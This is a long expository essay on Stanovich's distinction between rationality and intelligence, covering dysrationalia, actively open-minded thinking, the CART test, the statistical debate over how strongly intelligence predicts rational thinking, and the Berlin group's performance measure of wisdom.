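Stanovich calls people cognitive misers because they tend to use the least demanding way of thinking that gives them an answer. He attributes some errors to this tendency and others to problems with mindware.

It can be hard to tell which kind of error someone has made. An answer of 10 cents looks the same whether the person never doubted it or gave up halfway through checking. *Notes on the rationality quotient* (2017) describes someone who knows Bayes' rule but can't do the arithmetic in their head, which could count as a lack of either mindware or processing power. *Heuristics and biases* notes that deciding whether to trust an intuition takes reflection, but replacing it with something better also takes algorithmic resources.

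Stanovich accepts that tests of rationality partly measure intelligence. He and Toplak regard rationality as the broader construct, drawing on both cognitive capacity and thinking dispositions. Erceg and colleagues go further and describe computational power as necessary but not sufficient for rational thought. On either view, scores on rationality and intelligence tests should correlate, and they do, though Stanovich and West put most of the correlations at only about .20 to .35.

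### Dysrationalia and odd beliefs

Stanovich introduced the word dysrationalia in 1993, by analogy with learning disabilities. Psychologists often diagnosed a reading disability when a child read much worse than their IQ would predict. Dysrationalia is the same kind of gap, but between IQ and rational thinking.

A gap of this kind depends on what the IQ test contains. Stanovich (1993), in *Dysrationalia*, points out that learning disabilities defined by such a gap become more or less common depending on how many skills the test covers. Similarly, if IQ tests included problems like the virus problem, fewer people would have high IQs and poor rational thinking. The term "dysrationalia" therefore describes a mismatch between two measurements but doesn't explain it.

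Part of Stanovich's explanation is that intelligent people can acquire bad mindware. A mindware gap is missing knowledge, while contaminated mindware is something a person has learned that leads them to act against their own goals (*Contaminated Mindware*, 2016). *A Taxonomy of Bias* cites a survey of a Canadian club of Mensa, the society for people with very high IQ scores. Of the members, 44% believed in astrology and 51% in biorhythms, the theory that fixed cycles starting at birth govern people's moods and abilities. A high IQ therefore doesn't rule out such beliefs, but we can't tell whether it makes them less likely without figures for otherwise similar people with ordinary IQs. People who join Mensa may also differ from other people with high IQs.

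Sternberg thought this kind of evidence was dangerous. The online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG) quotes his objection that Stanovich had fallen into the trap of "labeling people as 'dysrational' who have beliefs that he does not accept". Stanovich replied that people could misuse any psychological construct, including intelligence, which Sternberg studied.

That reply deals with misuse but leaves a harder problem, which is that a questionnaire records only what a person believes. If rational beliefs are those that fit a person's evidence, we also need to know what evidence the person has. Someone who believes in curses because everyone they trust has always believed in them may be handling their evidence reasonably. This is harder to say of an educated Canadian who believes in astrology and could easily look up the evidence against it. Odd beliefs are therefore some evidence of poor thinking,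 but the strength of that evidence depends on the believer's circumstances.

If Stanovich is right, people who do well on rationality tasks should also hold fewer odd beliefs, even though the tasks don't ask about those beliefs. Erceg and colleagues tested this with 159 Croatian university students. They measured intelligence with abstract puzzles, and rational thinking with logic problems, the bat-and-ball problem and others like it, and 11 heuristics-and-biases tasks. The students also rated their agreement with 13 statements about luck, astrology, prophetic dreams and similar matters. Agreement had almost no correlation with intelligence (−.04) and a weak negative one with rational thinking (−.18).

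Erceg and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that intelligence and rational thinking are fundamentally different constructs. With 159 people, the true correlation between odd beliefs and intelligence could plausibly be as strong as −.19, about the same as the correlation between odd beliefs and rational thinking. Most of the students were also above average in intelligence and not very superstitious, and correlations tend to be smaller in such a uniform group.

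### Thinking dispositions

According to Stanovich, whether people stop and think is determined by their thinking dispositions rather than their intelligence. These dispositions are habits such as collecting information before making up one's mind, considering future consequences, and holding opinions only as firmly as the evidence warrants.

The thinking disposition Stanovich has studied most is actively open-minded thinking, a term he took from Baron. It means being willing to consider other views and evidence against one's own, and to put off reaching a conclusion. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire that asks people how much they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", where disagreement earns a higher score. The 13-item version that Stanovich and Toplak now recommend has a reliability of .84.

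A questionnaire about one's own open-mindedness predicts rational thinking quite well. Stanovich and Toplak report that scores on a 30-item version correlated with all 20 parts of their rationality test, and improved on predictions from cognitive ability alone for 17 of them. Error in the ability measure could account for some of that improvement. Open-minded people also tend to be less superstitious, with correlations of −.44 in a university sample and −.59 in an online one.

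The questionnaire's history gives some support to Sternberg's worry. Several research groups found that religious people scored much lower on it, with correlations between −.58 and −.70. Stanovich and Toplak traced this partly to questions that asked whether people should revise their "beliefs" when they meet contrary evidence. A religious person may take this to mean faith in God, while a secular person may think of something trivial, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter. When researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", one correlation with religious belief fell from −.42 to −.20. Stanovich and Toplak admit that everyone who wrote the original questions was secular, and that they would probably have noticed the problem sooner if the results had favored religious people.

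They are more troubled by a failure involving myside bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that favor what one already wants to believe. Avoiding this bias is close to the definition of actively open-minded thinking, but people who score high on the questionnaire show about as much myside bias as anyone else.

Stanovich and Toplak suggest that convictions are different from ordinary beliefs. They ask readers to imagine a planet where roses are always brown. Anyone could easily accept that, but most readers would want to argue if people there said that left-handers were morally inferior. Open-minded people may be good at setting aside an intuition in the Linda problem but no better than others at setting aside a conviction. People who show strong myside bias on one issue also do not tend to show it on another. How biased people are seems to depend more on the belief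 than on the person, so there may be no general trait for a questionnaire to measure.

### A test of rational thinking

The rationality test is the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which has 20 subtests. Stanovich, West and Toplak published it in their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*.

| Area | Subtests | Example of a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about chance and evidence | Probabilistic and statistical reasoning; scientific reasoning | Allowing for how rare the virus is |
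| Avoiding miserly thinking, tested directly | Reflection versus intuition; belief bias in logic problems; ratio bias; disjunctive reasoning | Preferring 1 chance in 10 to 8 chances in 100 |
| Avoiding miserly thinking, tested indirectly | Framing; anchoring; preference anomalies; argument evaluation; knowledge calibration; temporal discounting | Making the same choice when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses |
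| Useful knowledge | Probabilistic numeracy; financial literacy; sensitivity to expected value; risk knowledge | Knowing which of two dangers kills more people |
| Contaminated mindware | Superstitious thinking; antiscience attitudes; conspiracy beliefs; dysfunctional personal beliefs | Rejecting the idea that an object can bring luck |

Stanovich told the John Templeton Foundation, which helped fund the work, that the team deliberately chose tasks that combine knowledge and processing in different proportions. The virus problem, for example, depends a lot on knowledge, while the problem about Jack, Anne and George hardly depends on it.

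Each subtest contributes a set number of points to an overall score. The full test takes about three hours, according to *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*. *Associations among the Subtests* describes a short form with 11 of the subtests, which most people can finish in under two hours. The short form keeps the direct tests of miserly thinking and the subtests on reasoning about chance and evidence, probabilistic numeracy and contaminated mindware.

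Four other questionnaires measure thinking dispositions, including actively open-minded thinking, but don't count toward the total. Stanovich and Toplak explain that more of a disposition isn't always better. Someone who reconsidered every decision indefinitely would never act, whereas nobody can be too good at avoiding errors in probability.

Stanovich doesn't expect the parts of rationality to correlate as strongly as the parts of intelligence. The total CART score is therefore a bit like a decathlon score, since two people with the same total may be good at quite different things. The CART also can't show how a person compares with the general population. Stanovich calls it a prototype because it doesn't yet have the norms and percentiles that an IQ test has.

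Makay (2019), in *Book Review*, praises the project but lists several gaps. Questions about financial products and common risks suit some countries better than others. It is also unclear how well the test would work on people who had practiced for it. Practice is a bigger problem for a rationality test than for a vocabulary test, because someone who has seen the bat-and-ball problem before no longer has to notice the trap. Makay also counts myside bias among the important biases the CART leaves out, although Stanovich says the test assesses it.

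Sternberg's objection also applies to the contaminated-mindware subtests, where people lose points for what they believe, regardless of how they came to believe it. But only four of the 20 subtests are of this kind, and most of the others have answers that a critic could check with arithmetic or logic.

### Thin and broad rationality

All of this takes people's goals as given. The political scientist Jon Elster distinguished this thin conception of rationality from a broad one, which also evaluates the goals. *A Plea for Broad Rationality* (2016) illustrates the difference with a politician who wants to become a dictator and gradually gains power by spreading fear. The politician is rational in the thin sense because the plan works, but to judge rationality in the broad sense we also have to ask whether becoming a dictator is a goal worth having, which is close to what many people would call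 a question of wisdom.

The CART and similar tests mostly measure thin rationality. In a framing problem, for example, people choose between a safe option and a gamble, once with the outcomes described as gains and once with the same outcomes described as losses. They get full marks for choosing either option both times and lose marks only for switching, because a change of wording shouldn't change what they want. A few parts of the CART come closer to judging goals. For instance, it penalizes people who give too much weight to short-term rewards, on the assumption that they care about their long-term well-being. But no subtest assesses whether a person's main aims in life are good ones.

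Stanovich's account of how people can evaluate their own goals draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "wanton" for a creature that has desires but no attitude toward them. Most adults aren't wantons. A smoker named John may prefer smoking to not smoking (a first-order preference) but wish he preferred not smoking (a second-order preference). When the two conflict, John lacks what the philosopher Robert Nozick called rational integration.

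John can go up another level and ask whether the craving or the wish to be free of it matters more to him. If he sides with the wish, he has more reason to see a doctor or stay away from smoky bars. If he finds he cares more about smoking, the wish may fade. Stanovich doesn't think the highest level is automatically the true self, since a person can pick up harmful ideas about what to want just as easily as harmful desires. He compares the process to repairing a boat at sea, where sailors must stand on some planks while they replace others, and may be standing on a rotten one.

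This kind of reflection can lower people's scores on tests of thin rationality. Stanovich suggests that the struggle between levels makes people's first-order preferences less stable and more easily influenced by wording and context. He says humans are often less rational than bees if consistency is the only standard. Someone who is rethinking what they want could therefore do worse on a framing problem than someone who has never questioned their desires.

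Stanovich also doubts that better thinking would lead everyone to the same goals. He argues that people disagree about how much income inequality to accept, or how much economic growth to give up to limit global warming, largely because they have different values. He thinks more rationality wouldn't settle such disputes, and that assuming it would bring everyone around to one's own position is a form of myside bias.

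His account of higher-order preferences has a similar limit, because it tests a person's goals only against that person's other preferences. A would-be dictator who wants power, is glad to want it, and on reflection approves of being glad has no conflict to resolve. Someone who still thinks the goal is irrational has to appeal to a standard outside the dictator's preferences, and Stanovich's account of integration doesn't provide one.

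## How well does intelligence predict rational thinking?

Stanovich's theory allows for intelligent people who think badly, but it doesn't specify how common they are. Since the 1990s, Stanovich and Richard West have given university students heuristics-and-biases tasks and compared the results with measures of cognitive ability, often scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. They found that some errors are rarer among students with higher ability, while others are about as common among the most able students as among the rest.

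### Which biases shrink with ability?

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies that found no correlation between cognitive ability and many of the best-known biases. A further experiment found four biases that people with higher cognitive ability were better at avoiding.

| Bias | The error | Smaller in abler people? |
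|---|---|---|
| Denominator neglect | Preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Guessing "red" 70% of the time when 70% of the cards are red, instead of every time | Yes |
| Belief bias | Calling an argument valid because its conclusion is believable | Yes |
| Matching bias | Testing a rule by checking only the things it mentions | Yes |
| Conjunction effect | Rating "feminist bank teller" as likelier than "bank teller" | Hardly |
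| Base-rate neglect | Ignoring how common something is | Hardly |
| Framing effect | Changing one's choice when only the wording changes | Hardly |
| Anchoring | Letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate | Hardly |
| Outcome bias | Judging a decision by how it happened to turn out | Hardly |
| Sunk-cost effect | Carrying on because of money already spent | Hardly |
| Myside bias | Favoring one's own side when judging arguments | Hardly |

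Even when higher ability goes with better reasoning, the correlation is usually modest, about .20 to .35 for single tasks. The link is stronger for formal reasoning about probability. Burgoyne and colleagues cite correlations of around .50 between ability and scores on the CART's questions about probabilistic and statistical reasoning. In two experiments with over 900 people, Stanovich and West (1998, *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?*) found that people who saw why a test's false-positive rate matters had higher ability scores than those who didn't.

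The "hardly" entries depend on the experiment's design. Stanovich and West say that several of these biases are nearly independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem (a between-subjects design). For example, one group might judge how likely Linda is to be a bank teller while another judges how likely she is to be a feminist bank teller, so nothing prompts anyone to compare the two descriptions. When Burgoyne and colleagues showed people both descriptions together, scores on these problems correlated at .39 with scores on a test of abstract patterns.

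Stanovich and West's explanation is that intelligence helps when a task makes it clear that people should set aside their first response. In a typical belief-bias problem, the instructions tell people to assume that all things that are smoked are good for the health, and to judge only whether the conclusion follows. Everyone knows what to do, and more intelligent people are better at doing it. When a task doesn't make this clear, more intelligent people often don't notice that they need to override their first response.

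People rarely get that signal in daily life. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* quotes Daniel Kahneman's remark that "much of life resembles a between-subjects experiment". A patient, for example, hears the risks of an operation described in only one way. The weak correlations from between-subjects experiments may therefore better reflect how people behave outside the laboratory. But they are less certain, because researchers can't calculate a bias score for someone who sees only one version. They can only test whether the difference between the groups shown each version is smaller among more intelligent people, which takes many more participants than detecting an ordinary correlation.

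Higher ability can also reduce a bias without eliminating it. The economists Shapiro and Benjamin, in *Does Cognitive Ability Reduce Psychological Bias?*, studied Harvard undergraduates and Chilean high school students. Those with higher ability were more patient about short-term rewards and less afraid of small gambles, which is more rational by the standards of economic theory. Even the most able students showed significant biases.

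### Myside bias

The best evidence that intelligence can fail to prevent irrational thinking comes from studies of myside bias. In the 1980s, David Perkins found that more intelligent people came up with more arguments about an issue, but intelligence was much less related to how many arguments they gave against their own position. Paul Klaczynski later asked people to criticize flawed experiments, some of which supported their opinions and some of which didn't. People with higher verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both kinds, but they were just as inclined as everyone else to be more lenient toward experiments that supported their opinions.

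Stanovich and West tested this without hinting that they were studying bias. They told one group that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the US government was considering a ban. About 78% supported the ban. Another group read that the Ford Explorer was equally dangerous and that Germany was considering a ban, and only 51% supported that ban. The bias was as common among people above the median in ability as among those below it.

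Some of that gap may not be bias, since Americans could reasonably feel that they shouldn't tell Germany what to ban. But Stanovich and West found the same pattern in beliefs that this objection doesn't apply to. Smokers were less likely to accept that secondhand smoke is harmful, and people who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer. Stanovich and West examined 15 such issues and found none on which the bias was smaller in the more intelligent half of the group.

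Nearly all of these participants were university students, and correlations are smaller in a group whose members are similar in ability. That is probably only part of the explanation. If the true correlation in the general population were .30, and students' ability scores were 60% as spread out, the correlation among students would still be about .19, but several of the studies found correlations of practically zero.

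Intelligence does little to stop people from favoring their own side, at least among students, but we can't conclude that resistance to myside bias is a general trait that some people have and others lack. How biased people are seems to depend more on the issue than on the person. The inventory also lists myside bias among the biases that researchers have measured only with single questions, so nobody can say how reliable the scores are.

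Stanovich puts the bias blind spot, the belief that other people are biased but one isn't, in the same category. In *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*, an interview in the magazine Orbiter, he says that cognitive ability provides "no inoculation at all" against it. However, researchers have mostly relied on self-reported SAT scores to measure cognitive ability.

### Ritchie's objection

In *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, the psychologist Ritchie (2017) thinks the CART data undermine the claim that IQ tests miss rationality. Stanovich, West and Toplak report in their book that total CART scores correlated at .695 with a short ability measure made up of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. The ability measure therefore accounted for about 48% of the variation in CART scores. Ritchie expects that a fuller IQ test, or an analysis using latent variables, would show an even stronger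 correlation.

It may seem odd that tasks with correlations of .20 to .35 can add up to a test with a correlation of .695. But adding tasks together averages out much of what is peculiar to each of them, including noise. Suppose that 20 equally weighted subtests each correlate at .30 with ability and at .15 with one another. The correlation between the total and ability is then:

20 × .30 ÷ √(20 + 20 × 19 × .15) ≈ .68

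Stanovich's weak correlations and Ritchie's strong one can therefore both be right. Intelligence predicts quite well how many errors a person will make across a long and varied test, though it only weakly predicts whether they will make one particular error.

Stanovich's theory is consistent with a high overall correlation between intelligence and rational thinking. Stanovich and Toplak describe intelligence as one of several things that help people do well on heuristics-and-biases tasks, and the CART's designers classed ten of its 20 subtests as making heavy demands on mental processing. They expected ability to affect scores on such subtests, but they claim that thinking dispositions and knowledge matter too.

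Ritchie would presumably reply that the authors should prove it. A new test should predict something that existing tests don't, but they say in their preface that they aren't concerned with this issue. Without such evidence, Ritchie argues, they risk the jangle fallacy, which is mistaking an old trait for a new one because it has a new name.

There is some evidence of this kind, but it mostly concerns how well one measure of rationality predicts another. Toplak, West and Stanovich found in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* that problems like the bat and the ball predicted performance on other bias tasks after controlling for intelligence and other abilities. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017), a reader's summary of the book, reports a similar result within the CART. A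 short test of probabilistic and scientific reasoning correlated at .79 with the remaining subtests and improved on predictions from ability and open-minded thinking.

One objection to these results is that reasoning problems also measure intelligence, so they may improve the prediction only by making up for error in the intelligence test. The bat-and-ball problem also requires arithmetic, and in some studies skill with numbers accounted for all of its power to predict good decisions.

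Results from questionnaires about thinking dispositions are harder to explain away because the questionnaires don't contain any problems to solve. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which such dispositions accounted for an extra 3% of the variation in rational thinking after allowing for SAT scores. That is small, but measurement error in the SAT probably didn't produce it. Suppose that dispositions were related to rational thinking only through ability, that they correlated at .30 with ability, and that ability correlated at .60 with rational thinking. If the ability test had a reliability of .80, dispositions would appear to explain well under an extra 1% of the variation.

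### A study with latent variables

Burgoyne and colleagues did the kind of analysis Ritchie had in mind and found correlations lower than .695. Their latent variable for rationality correlated at .54 with general intelligence and .56 with fluid intelligence. The 331 participants were aged 18 to 35, and about half had never been to college, so the sample was more varied than most in this field.

The participants took ten tests of fluid intelligence, working memory and attention control, which is the ability to stay focused on a goal and resist automatic responses. They also took four tests of rationality:

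- Seven problems like the one about Linda.
- Ten card problems. In one, people see cards marked A, D, 4 and 7, and choose two to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose the 4.
- Problems about stereotypes. A sample might contain 996 women and 4 men, and people read a description of a randomly chosen member that fits a stereotype of men.
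- Problems about diagnosis, such as estimating how likely someone is to have skin cancer after a positive test.

On the diagnosis problems, people who did better on the other tests tended to give answers further from the correct ones. Stanovich and West had found something similar in 1998. Burgoyne and colleagues suspect that the wording confused people, because some problems didn't properly state the false-positive rate. They left this test out of their main analysis, which was reasonable but made rationality look more like a single trait than it did in the full data.

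Among the other three tests, the latent variable accounted for 74% of the variation in the Linda-type problems, 33% in the stereotype problems and 11% in the card problems, which were so hard that people solved fewer than one in ten on average. The .54 figure therefore mostly reflects how intelligence relates to reasoning about probability. The CART covers much more, including financial knowledge and numeracy, and the ability measure used with it was mostly verbal. People who have learned more words have probably also learned more about money and statistics, which could explain why the CART's correlation was higher.

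Burgoyne and colleagues also asked whether the three tests had anything in common besides intelligence. They fitted a model with one factor for all 13 tests and another for the rationality tests alone. In this model, the Linda-type problems correlated at .45 with the general factor, and the stereotype problems at .31. If the general factor were the only link between the two kinds of problem, they would correlate with each other at .45 × .31, or about .14, but they correlated at .49.

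Something else must connect the two tests. It could be a habit of stopping to think, some knowledge of probability, or the format, since both tests use word problems in which people choose the more likely of two statements. Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that the format may be responsible and recommend using tests with different formats. They also admit that some of the stereotype problems don't have a clear right answer. A description can favor the rarer group about as strongly as the numbers favor the more common one, so a careful reasoner might be marked wrong.

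Attention control may partly explain why intelligence and rationality are related. Once Burgoyne and colleagues took it into account, working memory no longer correlated significantly with rationality, and the correlation for fluid intelligence fell from .56 to .32. This makes sense if rationality tests require people to resist a tempting answer, because the attention tests also required them to resist an automatic response. For example, people had to look away from a flash on a screen, or name the color of a word that spelled out a different color.

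It is hard to know how much attention control contributes, though. At first it correlated at .93 with fluid intelligence, too high for the researchers to tell the two apart. They separated them by removing one of the four attention tests, and a different choice of tests might have changed how much each appeared to contribute.

### Decision-making and life outcomes

A good answer to Ritchie would be to show that a rationality test predicts how people's lives go, after allowing for their intelligence. The best evidence comes from the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, which Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues published in 2007. Its seven tasks measure, among other things, whether people resist framing effects, ignore sunk costs, apply decision rules correctly, and judge accurately how much they know.

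Burgoyne and colleagues report that scores on the battery correlated at .61 with Raven's Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence, and at .50 with reading comprehension. People who scored low on the battery reported more bad outcomes in life, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. Other studies have linked low decision-making competence to bankruptcy in adults and delinquency in adolescents.

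The battery probably measures something besides fluid intelligence, though we can check this only roughly. Burgoyne and colleagues found a reliability of .81 for a shortened version of Raven's Matrices. If the battery were just a noisier test of the same trait, a correlation of .61 would mean that its reliability was only about .46. But *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) reports reliabilities of .54 to .77 for the seven individual tasks, and the total should be at least as reliable as a typical task.

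The cause of the bad outcomes is still uncertain. Participants reported the outcomes themselves, and people with less money or education may have more bad outcomes for reasons that have little to do with how they make decisions. Controlling for fluid intelligence doesn't remove those differences. These correlations are better evidence than one bias task predicting another, but we can't infer from them how much making people more rational would improve their lives.

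### Is rationality one trait?

So far, "rationality" has meant a total score or a latent variable. Either one measures a trait only if people who avoid one bias also tend to avoid others. Stankov would treat rationality like an ability only if the bias measures are reliable, correlate well enough with each other to form a single factor, and correlate moderately with intelligence.

Low reliability has been a serious problem in tests of rational thinking. Many researchers gave people one question for each of a dozen or so biases and added up the results. Berthet reports a reliability of .48 for one such total, based on 15 classic tasks, and .37 and .23 for two others. If a total with a reliability of .37 had an observed correlation of .30 with a good intelligence test (reliability .85), correcting for the unreliability of both would raise the correlation to about .53. Some of the evidence that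 rationality has little to do with intelligence may therefore just reflect unreliable tests.

The two lowest figures come from Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*. They wrote two versions of a questionnaire, covering the same 13 biases in different words, and gave them to 1,279 people, mostly Hungarian university students. The patterns of results didn't match. In a second study, 527 people answered questions that other researchers had already used, and again different questions about the same bias were not interchangeable. How well people do on a question about sunk costs seems to depend a lot on the story used in it.

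Aczel and colleagues also found that some tests of a particular bias count other errors as well. The gambler's fallacy, for example, is the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely. In one standard question, a gambler who usually wins one time in ten has just won three times in a row, and people estimate the chance of another win. Some researchers gave no credit to anyone who thought the chance had risen, although that is the opposite of the gambler's fallacy.

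Asking more questions about each bias makes its measurement more reliable. The heuristics-and-biases inventory, a 2023 review, covers 108 studies with nearly 59,000 participants and lists 41 biases that researchers have measured in individuals. Most of the reliabilities it reports are above .70, a common standard. But of the 78 studies that used several questions per bias, only 14 reported a reliability, and studies with poor results may have been less likely to get published. The estimates also range widely, from .17 to .85 for framing and from .03 to .76 for sunk costs.

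Better tests haven't made rationality look more unified. Stankov describes a study he did with Predrag Teovanović and Goran Knežević that measured seven biases, including anchoring, overconfidence and hindsight bias, with several questions each. The average correlation between the bias measures was just .06, compared with .29 between mental tests. The researchers needed at least two factors to describe the data, and these factors had an average correlation of .17 with fluid and crystallized intelligence. The bias measures were reasonably reliable, so noise can't explain such weak relationships.

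Other studies have found a common factor, as Burgoyne and colleagues did. The inventory suggests that the result depends on the choice of tasks, since studies with more varied tasks tend to find several factors. Unsurprisingly, people who do well on one kind of probability problem tend to do well on another. Overconfidence and the sunk cost fallacy have less in common, and someone could easily be prone to one and not the other.

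Stankov and Ritchie criticize rationality tests for opposite reasons. Stankov doubts that biases measure an ability, partly because they correlate so weakly with intelligence, while Ritchie doubts that the CART measures anything very new because it correlates so strongly with intelligence. Both objections can't apply to the same test, but each fits the test it was made about. A set of varied biases may not seem to measure any ability, while a long test that requires a lot of knowledge and calculation can closely resemble an IQ test.

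Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences in Heuristics and Biases*, offer an explanation of what bias tasks do share. They gave 250 psychology students in Sydney seven of these tasks, along with fluid reasoning tests on which the students rated their confidence in each answer. The students also played a doctor diagnosing a made-up virus, and decided whether to treat each patient at once or order a blood test. These decisions showed how sure the students had to be before they acted.

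Students did better on the bias tasks if they reasoned well, were less confident in general, and needed to be surer before acting. Once Jackson and colleagues accounted for these three traits, the bias tasks no longer correlated with each other. Intelligence and a kind of caution explained what the tasks had in common in these data, so there was no need for a separate rationality factor. Stanovich also thinks that dispositions matter as well as ability, but Jackson and colleagues disagree with him about how they work. They propose that people hardly differ in how well they notice their own errors, and that careful people check more often, including when they are right.

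### How strong is the link overall?

The studies that combined several tasks found fairly similar correlations, except for the one on seven varied biases. The last column shows how many people with above-median intelligence would be below the median in rationality, calculated with the normal-distribution formula.

| Measure of rationality | Measure of intelligence | Correlation | Above the median in intelligence: share below it in rationality |
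|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors from seven varied biases (Stankov) | Fluid and crystallized intelligence | .17 | 45% |
| Set of rational thinking tasks (Stanovich and West, 1998) | SAT | .53 | 32% |
| Three tests, latent variable (Burgoyne and colleagues) | Ten tests, latent variable | .54 | 32% |
| Adult Decision-Making Competence | Raven's Matrices | .61 | 29% |
| CART, 20 subtests | Short, mostly verbal test | .695 | 26% |

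Even with the CART's correlation of .695 between intelligence and rationality, about a quarter of people in the upper half in intelligence would be below the median in rationality, although noise in the tests accounts for some of them. Among people two standard deviations above average in intelligence, only about 3% would be below average on the CART. If the correlation is right, very intelligent people are rarely bad at rational thinking in general, though many may have a particular bias.

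Erceg and colleagues propose that intelligence is necessary for rationality. These correlations can't settle whether that is true, because they don't show whether any people with low intelligence get high rationality scores.

At most, the data show that intelligence predicts performance on broad tests of rational thinking fairly well but far from perfectly, and that thinking dispositions add a little to the prediction. There is good evidence that intelligence and rational thinking aren't identical, but much weaker evidence that rationality is a single trait that a person could have in the way they have a high IQ.

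## How did the Berlin group turn wisdom into something testable?

Most questions on a rationality test have an answer you can check with arithmetic or logic. But people also hope a wise person can help with problems that have no such check, such as whether to end a marriage or what to say to a suicidal friend. In the 1980s, Paul Baltes and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin began testing how well people think about these problems. They used a performance measure of wisdom, in which raters score a person's answer to a difficult life problem instead of relying on the person's own rating of their wisdom.

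In *Wisdom*, Baltes and Staudinger (2000) define wisdom as expert knowledge and judgment about the "fundamental pragmatics of life". By this they mean the conduct and meaning of human life, including how to plan, manage and understand a good life. Someone with this knowledge understands how lives usually develop and how much they vary, what obligations people have, and how little anyone can know in advance. They also include questions that may never have an answer, such as whether a divine being exists. They don't claim their test covers everything "wisdom" means, and they doubt any single method could.

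### Why expertise?

Expertise was an important topic in psychology in the 1980s. In the textbook chapter *Wisdom*, Glück describes expertise as knowledge that people gain through long experience and practice in one domain. Much of the research was about chess, including how expert players and novices differ in the way they picture and solve problems.

Treating wisdom as expertise gave the Berlin group predictions to test. Experts need years of practice, a strong wish to improve and usually guidance from mentors, so very wise people should be rare. Growing old shouldn't be enough to make someone wise, because age doesn't guarantee that kind of practice. People whose work constantly involves other people's life problems should do better than equally educated people in other jobs.

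Wisdom is harder to score than chess. Chess players win or lose, so a researcher who knows nothing about the game can still find out who is good at it. Good advice about life can turn out badly through bad luck, and people with different values may disagree about whether it did. Baltes and Staudinger accept that wisdom is an "open and ill-defined body of knowledge", but they assume it has a core that people can recognize. As evidence, they report that many people, after some training, largely agree about which answers are better.

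This agreement is weaker evidence than the result of a chess game, because raters who have studied the same manual will tend to agree whether or not its criteria are the right ones. Their agreement shows that they can apply the criteria consistently, but the group needed other evidence that the criteria were right.

### From a spoken answer to a score

Participants first practice thinking aloud. A researcher then gives them a short problem about an imaginary person. In one problem, the person gets a phone call from a good friend who says they can't go on and have decided to end their life. In another, people look back and realize they haven't achieved what they once planned. Participants say what the person should consider and do, and they can talk for as long as they like. The researchers record and transcribe the answer.

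Trained raters then score the transcript on five criteria:

- **Factual knowledge** about human nature, relationships, social norms and the course of people's lives.
- **Procedural knowledge**, such as how to give advice, weigh goals against each other, handle conflicts and find an alternative if a plan fails.
- **Life-span contextualism**, which means considering the different parts of a person's life, such as family, work and culture, as well as their past and future.
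- **Value relativism**, which means recognizing and tolerating differences in what people value.
- **Recognition and management of uncertainty**, which means knowing that one's information is limited and the future is unpredictable, and having ways to deal with this.

The first two criteria apply to any expertise, since a chess master also knows many facts and procedures. Baltes and Staudinger consider the other three specific to wisdom. "Value relativism" is a slightly misleading name, because they believe that some values are universal and that wisdom includes concern for the common good.

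Glück describes a panel of ten raters, two for each criterion, who judge on a seven-point scale how similar a participant's answer is to an ideally wise one. The participant's score is the average of the ten ratings. Baltes and Staudinger call an answer wise only if it rates high on all five criteria, for example above 5 on each.

The scores are fairly consistent. When adults took the test again after 12 months, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from .65 to .94. Ratings on the five criteria correlated with one another at between .50 and .77. If *r* is the typical correlation between two criteria, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of all five:

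5*r* ÷ (1 + 4*r*)

This comes to between .83 and .94, which is much better than most early tests of bias. But some of that consistency may have little to do with wisdom, because all the raters read the same transcript, and a long, articulate answer gives each of them more to reward.

### The girl who wants to marry

In one of the Berlin problems, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and participants say what she, or someone advising her, should consider and do. Baltes and Staudinger published shortened versions of a low-scoring and a high-scoring answer. The two answers below are invented, but they differ in similar ways.

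One person says that 15 is far too young. The girl's parents should forbid it, and there is nothing more to discuss.

Another person would also advise her not to marry, because people change a lot after 15 and she might have to give up school. But this person would first want to know why she is in such a hurry. She might be pregnant, seriously ill or desperate to get away from a violent home. She might belong to a community where girls often marry young, and her family might see the matter very differently. The person would ask about this calmly, since she may stop talking if she hears a refusal first. If she mainly wants to leave home, she might be able to live with a relative. The person would still advise her to wait, because so much is unclear and a decision to wait is much easier to reverse than a marriage.

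Raters might score the two answers like this:

| Criterion | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 2: only that 15 is young | 6: how people change after 15, and why a girl might want to marry |
| Procedural knowledge | 1: nothing except a refusal | 7: how to start the conversation, what to ask, and another way to leave home |
| Life-span contextualism | 1: nothing about her circumstances | 6: her health, family, schooling and future |
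| Value relativism | 1: only the speaker's own view | 6: her family's possible view, without necessarily agreeing with it |
| Recognition and management of uncertainty | 1: no doubt at all | 6: important facts still missing, and a preference for a step she can reverse |
| Average | 1.2 | 6.2 |

The second answer is wise by the group's rule because every rating is above 5. Suppose a third person gave nearly the same answer but was certain that the girl was running away from a violent home. Its rating for uncertainty might be only 3. The average would still be above 5, at 5.6, but the answer would not count as wise.

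Both people in the example think the girl shouldn't marry now, so the difference in their scores comes from how they reason about it. Scoring the reasoning makes sense for a test without an answer key, but it could be unfair to someone who considered and dismissed the exceptions without mentioning them. The researchers partly guarded against this, since the person who gave the published low-scoring answer was prompted further and only repeated that the idea was irresponsible and crazy.

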